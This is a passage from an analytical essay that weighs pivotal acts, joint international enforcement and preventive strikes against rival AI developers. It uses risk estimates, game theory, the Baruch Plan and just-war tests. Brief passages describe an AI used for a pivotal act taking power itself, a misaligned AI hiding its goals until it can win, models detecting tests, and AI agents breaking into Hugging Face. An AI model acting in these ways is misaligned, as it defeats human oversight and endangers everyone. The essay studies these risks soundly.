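This is possible, but AI work would start again, as Iraq's nuclear work did, unless somebody stayed to enforce a ban, perhaps for decades. Suppose the enforcers have a 2% chance each year of starting to abuse their position. The chance that they do so within 30 years is about 45%.

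One supporter of pivotal acts has suggested a gentler kind, in which an AGI would create fast-thinking digital copies of the best human thinkers. The copies would monitor AI projects around the world and intervene only when a project was becoming dangerous. This would destroy far less property, but someone would still be watching everyone and deciding when to intervene, with no obvious end date.

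Stopping other developers can remain a single act if something else then takes over, such as defences that can cope with a dangerous AI. The AI's owners can't guarantee that this will happen, so they should plan for the case in which it doesn't. In that case, they would have strong reason to keep their power a little longer.

### Promises to give up power

Whoever stopped the other developers might promise to step down once the danger had passed. They could make this promise sincerely and still not step down, because they would decide whether the danger had passed. They could honestly say it hadn't as long as anyone could build another AI.

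For about three centuries, Roman dictators received emergency powers for up to six months and then gave them up. They had rivals who could have forced them to. By the time Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, he had beaten his main rivals' armies.

As in Patell and Guest's model, such a promise is believable only if the holder would lose enough by breaking it. A holder that had stopped every rival would have removed the people who could punish it for breaking its promise.

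AI might help solve this problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI could let people make commitments that they cannot later undo. For example, a company could train its enforcement AI to shut down after five years, whatever anyone told it. But before the company acted, outsiders would have to check that the AI really would shut down and that the company had no second one. Outsiders without advanced AI of their own might not be able to tell, and a company planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to let them check.

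A deadline that nobody can change may also shut the AI down while the danger is still there, but a company that can extend the deadline in an emergency can stay in power by declaring an emergency. It would be more convincing to share control from the start by letting each of several governments switch the system off, because that does not rely on anyone's future behaviour, but the company would then no longer be acting alone.

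### Will power concentrate anyway?

Another defence is that somebody will end up with this much power whatever happens, so it might as well be somebody careful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody tries to seize power. Governments and companies serve people largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, they will have less reason to care what people want.

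*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. The estimate rests largely on gut feeling. One of the two largest routes to this outcome is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. A democracy that stopped its rivals would close off this route, which supports the defence to some extent. The other route is a democratic leader teaming up with a top AI company, and stopping rivals would make that easier.

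But even on this estimate there is a 77% chance that power will not become so concentrated, partly because developers compete. The short gap between the leading developers is alarming if any of them might destroy the world, but it also makes it hard for one to dominate the others. A pivotal act would remove that danger, but it would also remove the competition that limits any one developer's power.

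The estimate for company leaders acting without a government is only about 8%, mainly because governments can see a company becoming too powerful and have the means to stop it. That low estimate isn't reassuring in the case of "burn all GPUs", because a company that could do that against the will of the world's governments would already be too powerful for them to stop.

### Is a bad ruler better than extinction?

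The defence that Yudkowsky's readers are most likely to find convincing is that people can survive a tyrant. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, the worst crimes of totalitarian regimes in the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, and perhaps more than 100 million. Most of humanity lived through them, and most of those regimes are gone. Somebody who thinks that later developers will almost certainly kill everyone could reasonably prefer almost any ruler. (How much worse extinction is than a tyranny that never ends is a separate question.)

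However, the AI used for a pivotal act might take power for itself, so the act doesn't simply trade one danger for the other. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power can't easily use other people to control the AI, so a pivotal act could cause the extinction it was meant to prevent.

Any ambitious leader can also make this argument, claiming that the alternative is the end of the world, and some will believe it. Bostrom and others have described a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". If enough people can each take a drastic step alone, somebody will probably take it, even if it is a very bad idea. If ten developers could each stop all the others, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance that at least one did so would be about 65%. The one that acted would probably be the one that most overestimated the danger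 from everyone else, or its own fitness to rule.

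## Does acting jointly instead of alone remove the danger?

Acting jointly is one answer to the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most mistaken actor to decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the curse can arise even if everyone means well and nobody is biased towards acting. The average of many independent guesses about an action's value tends to be close to the truth. But when anyone can act alone, the highest guess determines whether the action is taken, and that guess tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

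### The most mistaken actor decides

Suppose attacking other developers would do more harm than good, and ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one attacks.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared Germany was working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded he had overestimated the German threat.

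The 40% figure assumes that the errors are independent, and actors who see the same evidence will often make the same mistake or none. But the model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. A company deciding whether to destroy its competitors' hardware would have a lot to gain, so its chance of talking itself into a harmful attack could be well above 5%.

Sharing evidence before acting would help, unless the evidence is dangerous to share. An actor could also discount its own estimate, as sensible bidders do in an auction, because being the only one who wants to act suggests it has misjudged. In one version of the model, four actors who cannot communicate should each act only if they estimate that the benefits exceed the harms by at least one standard deviation of their error.

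Bostrom and colleagues' other remedy is to let the group decide, by following existing laws, holding a vote or even imagining how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the safety problems together. They kept to the agreement until a conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

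If six of the ten actors had to agree before anyone attacked, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall from 40% to about three in a million. This again assumes that their errors are independent, but governments can share a mistake. Britain and the United States were both wrong about Iraq's weapons when they invaded together in 2003. If there is a 3% chance that all ten governments are relying on the same false intelligence, a vote cannot bring the risk below 3%.

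Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. Suppose an attack is necessary, any of the ten can veto it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The chance that somebody blocks it is then about 40%. The five countries with a veto in the UN Security Council also use it to protect their own interests and those of their allies. Somebody who expects the next developer to kill everyone will worry more about a mistaken veto than a mistaken attack.

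A majority vote guards against both errors, but it raises the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to act would leave out people who never acquired the means because they thought the act was wrong. It would also leave out nearly everyone affected. They see a case for excluding a country that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

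### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs it. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using R1. The agreement's restrictions on research would also cover work on better AI chips.

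American and Chinese intelligence agencies would check compliance separately, and a shared technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. A member could also request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the council approved, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and it would have to do so up to 20 times a year.

As a last resort, members could attack a rule-breaker's hardware. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not annex the rule-breaker's territory or try to change its government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

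The rules are, oddly, stricter for inspections than for strikes. An inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, so either the United States or China could block one. But any member with "credible evidence" could strike without a vote, and the council would review the attack afterwards. If ten members had the means to strike, each with a 5% chance of misreading the evidence, the chance of a mistaken strike would be 40% again.

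Scher and colleagues hope members will wait for a ruling. A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. They also argue, rightly, that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. But a government that can cite a treaty will find a strike easier to justify, including a mistaken one. Requiring a vote first would reduce this danger, but if the vote had to be unanimous, the United States and China could each protect its own secret projects.

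### Is a joint attack less likely to start a war?

The airstrikes that Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 would be force of this kind, used by the members of an agreement against a state that refuses to join. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis points out that this proposal assumes that other countries can see dangerous AI development while there is still time to stop it, and that stopping it at that point would prevent superintelligence.

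A hold-out could hit back just as hard no matter how many governments approved the attack. It also would not be bound by the promise not to retaliate, which only members make. Joint approval matters mainly because it could affect what the hold-out's allies do.

The UN approved both the Korean War and the Gulf War, but the powers most likely to intervene had agreed to stay out of only the second. In June 1950 the Security Council called on members to help South Korea repel an invasion from the North. The Soviet Union was boycotting the council, and the Communist government in Beijing had no seat. China entered the war that October, and the fighting lasted until 1953. In November 1990 the council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The Soviet Union, which had long armed Iraq, voted in favour, and no country fought on Iraq's side.

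Suppose, with invented numbers, that bombing a hold-out has a 5% chance of starting a war with the hold-out and an independent 10% chance of bringing in its powerful ally. The total chance of war is then 14.5%. If the ally approves the strike beforehand and its chance of intervening falls to 1%, the total falls to about 6%. But if the hold-out has nuclear weapons and a 50% chance of responding with force, the ally's approval lowers the total only from 55% to just over 50%.

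Joint action could make a strike on a small, isolated country much safer, but it would do little to make a strike on Russia safer. It could even make a war larger if the attacked country fired at every country that had approved the strike.

The worst case is that a leading member cheats. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China obeyed limits on AI. It thinks China is behind in developing models and in the hardware to run them, and would gain by speeding up while everyone else slowed down. It compares such cheating to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet behaviour under nuclear arms control.

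The Soviet biological weapons programme is another reason to take the risk of cheating seriously. But China would gain from cheating only if its leaders thought they could control what they built, and the draft, unlike the biological weapons treaty, does not rely on their promises. If inspectors caught China cheating, however, one nuclear power would have to decide whether to bomb another, and the other members' support would not make an attack much safer.

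### The Baruch Plan

Governments considered putting a dangerous technology under joint control in 1946, when only one country had it. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control the world's uranium from the mine onwards, run every plant that could make bomb material, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. This would make inspections easier, because anyone else running such a plant would obviously be breaking the rules.

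Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He thought a country that seized one of the international authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, so there would be no time for long debates.

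Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet alternative, which would ban atomic weapons first. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes Molotov's worry that autumn about American criticism that Soviet proposals left out inspection. Stalin let him add international control, but only within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

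Baruch's manner did not help the negotiations. Time's *Atomic Age* complained that he treated the slightest suggested change as an outrage and gave Gromyko three days to agree. It also expressed doubt that punishment would work, because a country immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse to be punished.

The plan's supporters answered that a grave violation might give other countries the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, according to a report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. MIRI's draft, written nearly eighty years later, invokes the same right. In both cases, countries that could not rely on a joint decision would act alone.

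At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and *International Control*, a history by the U.S. Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The United States and the Soviet Union both went on building bombs.

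A better negotiator might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The plan is weak evidence about whether joint enforcement works, because it never took effect. It is better evidence that a large majority achieves little if the country of most concern votes the other way.

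The developer of the first safe AI would be in the position the United States was in with the atomic bomb. If it offered to share control once inspections were working, its rivals would have to give up their own projects while it still had the only finished system. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by stopping everyone before anybody has a superintelligence. It also gives China an equal place on the council, whereas the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted. But both plans are weak if a government wants the technology more than it fears it, as Stalin did with the bomb, which he had good reason to think he could control.

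### When would the United States and China hold back?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) try to work out when restraint would be in the interests of two countries racing to build AGI. Each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets a benefit A, and the other gets B. If only one country speeds up, the slower one still has a chance x, less than half, of finishing first. If either speeds up, both suffer a loss c for the added danger of disaster.

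Speeding up alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is therefore worth doing, even against a rival that holds back, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The left side is then 20, so each country will race if c is 10. If c is 30, both do best by holding back together. The table shows what one country can expect.

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
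|---|---|---|
| Hold back, c = 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Race, c = 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Hold back, c = 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Race, c = 30 | 50 | 30 |

Even with the greater harm, a country that expects its rival to race should race too, because the danger exists either way and holding back only reduces its chance of winning. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Inspections could raise that confidence from, say, 50% to 80%, which would be enough to justify holding back.

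This result depends on a second racer adding no danger. If two reckless projects are more likely to cause a disaster than one, a country has some reason to hold back no matter what its rival does.

In another version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, which may take many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and the countries collect ordinary profits from AI in the meantime. Let C be a country's profit per round when both hold back, and F its profit when it speeds up alone. Restraint is then stable if

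((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

With c at 10, the second bracket is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, C needs to exceed F by only about 1.1, but if the chance is 50%, C needs to exceed F by 10. An agreement should therefore be easier to keep while AGI still seems far away. Governments could also help by using trade to make restraint more profitable or sanctions to make racing less profitable.

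Root (2026) reaches a gloomier result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest model, cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible once he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology.

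In both models, fear of a shared disaster is the main reason for restraint. We can't learn from either model how large that danger is, or whether Chinese and American leaders will believe in it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks, which is optimistic given how much the governments' experts disagree.

The models also leave out everyone else. Suppose that restraint needs five countries and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping to it. The chance that all five do is 59%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since any one country can break the agreement by itself. If the United States and China stopped together, they could deny most other countries the necessary chips, so the other three might not make much progress, but someone would still have to enforce the chip restrictions.

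### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the two countries. He described one race between a few companies and another between the superpowers, and said that only money and physical limits constrained either race (Ferguson, 2026).

The two governments have talked more since then. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed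 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported.

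None of these steps limits what anyone may build. The incident channel may be the most useful one, because a government that fears a rival's breakthrough could ask the rival about it before attacking. Scher and colleagues would start with similar steps to build confidence and add limits later. They think their full agreement lacks political support today.

### Which costs would joint action lower?

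Joint action would help most by reducing the fear that a plan causes before anyone carries it out. Members of an agreement would know the limits in advance and see the strongest countries accept them too. A country that held out would still be afraid, but it could negotiate or join.

The risk of war would fall if the country refusing to join was weak and its powerful allies had joined. It would remain high if that country, or a member caught cheating, had nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft also leaves the risk higher than necessary because it lets each member decide for itself when to attack.

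Joint action could increase secrecy, because a government that breaks a ban it has signed must hide that its project exists. Inspectors and informers would find some of these projects, but a council that must agree on every inspection might not send inspectors where they are most needed.

Acting jointly would reduce the danger of unaccountable power but not remove it. The United States and China could each stop the other from taking over the system, whereas nobody could stop a company that had disabled all its rivals. Other countries would have much less protection. Under the draft, the council could amend the agreement without their votes. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it afterwards if they thought it was building a superintelligence. Adding more countries to the council would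 make it fairer, but if every decision still had to be unanimous, each new member could also block an inspection.

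## How do the two dangers compare on one scale?

War, tyranny and rogue AI are different kinds of disaster, so to compare them we have to judge how bad each would be as well as how likely it is. One way is to measure each against human extinction. If a war would be 0.3 times as bad as extinction, a 20% chance of that war counts the same as a 6% chance of extinction, so it scores 6 points.

### The break-even point

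Let R be the residual risk, which builds up over many later projects, and let e be the share of R that action removes. Each cost of acting is the probability it adds, p, times its badness relative to extinction, w. Acting is better than doing nothing if

eR > p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …

The comparison should count only the probability of war that stopping later developers would add, since some wars would have happened anyway. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and leaves open whether deterrence or racing would raise it more. If both would raise it equally, deterrence adds no risk of war compared with a race.

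Secret projects lower e. In the earlier example where suppression stopped seventeen of twenty projects and drove the other three into secrecy, the total risk fell from 33% to 17%, so e was about 0.5. In the example where one careless developer carried on in secret, the risk rose from 23% to 30%, so e was about −0.3. Both values of e already include the danger from secret projects, so adding it to the dangers that suppression creates would count it twice.

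The table shows a worked example with invented numbers. The last risk the plan adds comes from competitors who hear about it and speed up before anyone has acted.

| Cost of acting | Added probability | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major war | 20% | 0.3 | 6 |
| Lasting tyranny | 10% | 0.6 | 6 |
| Extinction caused by a faster race | 3% | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | | 15 |

If R is 30% and acting adds 15 percentage points of risk, acting breaks even when e is 0.5. If it removes 80% of the original risk, that is a reduction of 24 points, and acting is clearly worthwhile. If it removes only 40%, the reduction is 12 points, and the world would have been safer if no one had acted.

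A company that used a powerful AI to disable its rivals would also add the risk that this AI turns against everyone. If that risk were 10%, the total added risk would rise to 25 points, and the company would have to remove more than 83% of the residual risk to reduce the overall danger.

### Whose estimate of R?

Published estimates of AI risk differ widely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with a strong record of predicting nearer events, gave 0.38%.

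AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), cites two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

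The table shows what follows if each figure is used as R.

| Estimate | R | e needed to justify costs of 15 points | Highest cost worth paying if e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | Impossible | 0.3 points |
| AI experts in the tournament, median | 3% | Impossible | 2.4 points |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | Impossible | 4 points |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 0.93 | 13 points |
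| Bengio | 20% | 0.75 | 16 points |
| Irving | 50% | 0.30 | 40 points |
| Williams | 70% | 0.21 | 56 points |

If R is below 15%, an attack that creates 15 points of danger would not be worth it, even if it removed all the risk. The researchers' median answer is below that threshold, and their mean is barely high enough that the attack could be justified. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers, so the result depends on how much weight one gives those answers.

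These figures differ from R in two ways. They include the danger from the first developer, but R assumes that a safe AI already exists, so R could be much lower. Many forecasters also probably expect governments to step in if things go badly. R is the risk if nobody steps in, so it could be higher for that reason. Williams's estimate comes closest to R on this second point because he assumed no intervention.

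The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent survey results, from May and June 2026. The median expert estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and a 2% chance if it progressed slowly. Even if every such catastrophe were as bad as extinction, a 10% chance would still be too low to justify the costs in the example.

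But the experts answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Paul Christiano, who had earlier hoped that aligned AI would gradually reduce the danger, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A "meaningful" risk could be 3% or 40%, and those two figures would lead to opposite conclusions about using force.

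### How bad are war and tyranny?

The weights depend partly on whether we count people not yet born. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, counts only people alive today and calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives on average. By the same count, a war that killed 30% of humanity would have a weight of 0.3, and the 6 points for war in the example would represent nearly 500 million deaths.

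In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for a lower weight. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

If Parfit was right, the weight of a war is roughly the chance that humanity never recovers from it. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Dividing these gives a rough estimate of the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction, which is 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters. These figures include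 AI catastrophes, which are probably more likely than a nuclear war to kill everyone, so Parfit's followers might give a war a weight of only 0.05.

People who care mainly about the long-term future would probably give tyranny more weight than others do. *Against racing to AGI* mentions the philosopher Will MacAskill's word "mistopia" for a permanently suboptimal world. If a tyranny never ended, humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved, which might be nearly as bad as extinction. If most people's lives under it were full of suffering, it could be worse than extinction. Somebody who thinks mainly about people alive today might care more that most of them would survive a tyranny.

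A tyranny that looks permanent may also fall. For example, the weight of 0.6 could be a two-thirds chance that the regime never ends, multiplied by a badness of 0.9 if it lasts forever.

| Main concern | Weight of war | Weight of tyranny | Total cost | Break-even e if R = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.3 | 0.6 | 15 points | 0.50 |
| People alive today | 0.3 | 0.2 | 11 points | 0.37 |
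| The long-run future | 0.05 | 0.9 | 13 points | 0.43 |

People with very different ethics can therefore reach similar totals, because those who worry less about a war tend to worry more about a permanent tyranny. But estimates of R differ by a factor of more than 180. People arguing about a strike should usually start with how likely a catastrophe is and how much of that risk the strike would remove. The chance of war also matters, since raising it from 20% to 50% in the original example would raise the break-even e from 0.5 to 0.8.

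Forecasts of tyranny are less helpful because they cover milder events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave the centralisation of power a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical precautions, but a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Neither survey covers how much attacking other developers would add to the danger, or whether the new regimes would last.

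Governments may also use weights that few philosophers would accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Suppose racing raises the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. An official who thinks a rival's dominance is as bad as extinction would race if doing so made dominance 10 points less likely. If dominance is only a fifth as bad, racing would have to make it 50 points less likely. *Against racing to AGI* notes that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, in which case a 10-point reduction would not justify the added risk.

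### Causing harm and allowing it

So far, a death in a war that a government starts has counted the same as a death from an AI that the government failed to stop. Many people reject this because they think causing harm is worse than allowing it. They think, for example, that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. If harm that a government causes counts twice as much as harm it allows, the harm from acting in the numerical example rises to 30 points. Acting then breaks even only if it removes all of the residual risk.

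Defenders of force can reply that stopping a reckless developer is more like self-defence than like the surgeon's crime. That is a fair description of an attack on the people creating the danger, but most who would die in a nuclear war had no part in creating that danger.

A government may also have a duty to protect people, which would make it wrong to stand by. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the right to life in international human rights law to AI. It argues that no goal, including medical research and national defence, could justify developing AI if the result were human extinction. This is a strong reason for a government to regulate its own companies, but a weaker reason to bomb a data centre in another country, because the right to life also protects the people nearby.

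Some philosophers think killing is normally worse than letting die but make an exception when enough lives are at stake. Certain extinction would surely qualify. A 30% chance of extinction is a less clear case, especially if the attack might not reduce it.

### The tests for a just war

Philosophers and lawyers have long held that a war is just only if force is the last resort. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it knows about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The owner of the first safe AI could offer its alignment method to everyone else. If it attacked them without first making this offer, force would not have been its last resort.

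The break-even calculation gives a practical reason for this test. If sharing the method cut R from 30% to 20%, an attack would have to remove 75% of the remaining 20 points to break even, instead of 50% of the original 30. The kind of reassurance that Patell and Guest propose is another alternative to try first. But a government does not have to try every alternative if a catastrophe would probably happen before it could finish.

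Force must also be proportionate, meaning that the harm it does should not outweigh the good. This test is close to the break-even calculation, which can go wrong if a government ignores harm to foreigners. If half of the expected deaths are abroad and the government leaves them out, the counted harm of war in the example falls from 6 points to 3, and the break-even e falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Proportionality also favours narrow attacks. Scher and colleagues would limit force to what is necessary to remove the threat, and end it once the threat has gone. A strike on one training cluster might meet that standard, but burning every GPU would not.

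A just war also needs a reasonable chance of success, which here means making a catastrophe less likely, not just destroying the building. Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of working and would remove 80% of the residual risk if it did. On average it would remove 40% of that risk, which is not enough in the example.

Imminence is the hardest test to meet. People usually accept force against an attack that is about to happen, partly because the threat is then fairly certain and there is no time for anything else. Defenders of MIRI's draft treaty can argue that waiting that long could be too late with AI, but nearly every preventive war has had a similar justification, including the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. *Against racing to AGI* takes the sensible middle position that the case for deterrence is strongest if there is substantial evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive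 advantage is imminent, and if nobody has a better way to limit the danger.

### Can guesses justify force?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this exercise as a basis for policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a good record, and that none of these is available for extinction by AI. It has never happened, and nobody has a reliable model of it. The blogger titotal makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. An estimate based on the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably be very low, but it would apply only to today's AI.

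We can't tell from a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions whether they exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. Someone who should put R at one in a million could therefore say 1% for a whole career without anyone noticing the error.

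They also object on political grounds. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants such limits has to justify the estimates behind them. They were mainly writing about restrictions on AI development, such as limits on releasing open models. The objection is much stronger against airstrikes, because the people being bombed are not voters in the country that made the estimate.

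Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give probabilities still act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and she asks by how much. One of their readers made the same point, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. A government that does nothing is betting that R is low or that action would not work.

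Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also argues that forecasts can be useful without a clear set of past cases. Forecasters on the site put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022. Around the time of the second forecast, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. But there have been many invasions, and the forecasters could see Russian troops gathering at the border. Her example is better evidence that people can estimate the chance of war, one of the dangers of acting, than that they can estimate R.

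So the reply shows that inaction needs a justification too, but it doesn't show that this justification must be as strong as the one for bombing. If an estimate turns out to be wrong, a government can loosen safety rules it has tightened, but it can't bring back people killed in a war it started.

### The value of waiting

Waiting is valuable if the government will learn something in the meantime, because it can still attack next year but cannot undo an attack.

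Suppose the government thinks R is equally likely to be 5% or 55%, which averages 30%. An attack would remove 80% of that risk but create 15 percentage points of new risk, so attacking now would lower the total risk by 9 points on average. If the government waits until it knows which figure is right, it will attack only if R is 55%, which would lower the total risk by 29 points. There is a 50% chance of that, so waiting would lower the risk by 14.5 points on average, 5.5 more than attacking now.

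That advantage disappears if waiting adds more than 5.5 percentage points of risk. If Williams's estimate is spread evenly over three years, a one-year wait would add about 33 points. On the tournament experts' estimate of 3% by 2100, it would add about 0.04 points. So people's estimates of R also affect whether they think there is time to wait for better evidence about it.

Waiting can also make an attack less effective, for instance because developers move underground or need fewer chips. In the example, if the attack would remove only 60% of the risk by the time the government knew the answer, waiting would be worth 9 points, the same as attacking now.

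All this assumes that clear evidence will arrive in time. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event does happen, the experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035. Some forecasters expected such warnings to prompt protective rules before anything worse happened. But an AI that hid its goals until it was strong enough to win would give no useful warning. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether anyone would notice a misaligned AI before it was in control, and that leading models can often detect when people are testing them.

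A warning may not settle the argument either. In the 2022 tournament, few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Hickman imagines how two people might react if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. A believer who had expected something like it might raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 10.2%. A sceptic might raise theirs a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a thousand, but that is still far below the 15% that would justify even a perfectly effective attack in the example.
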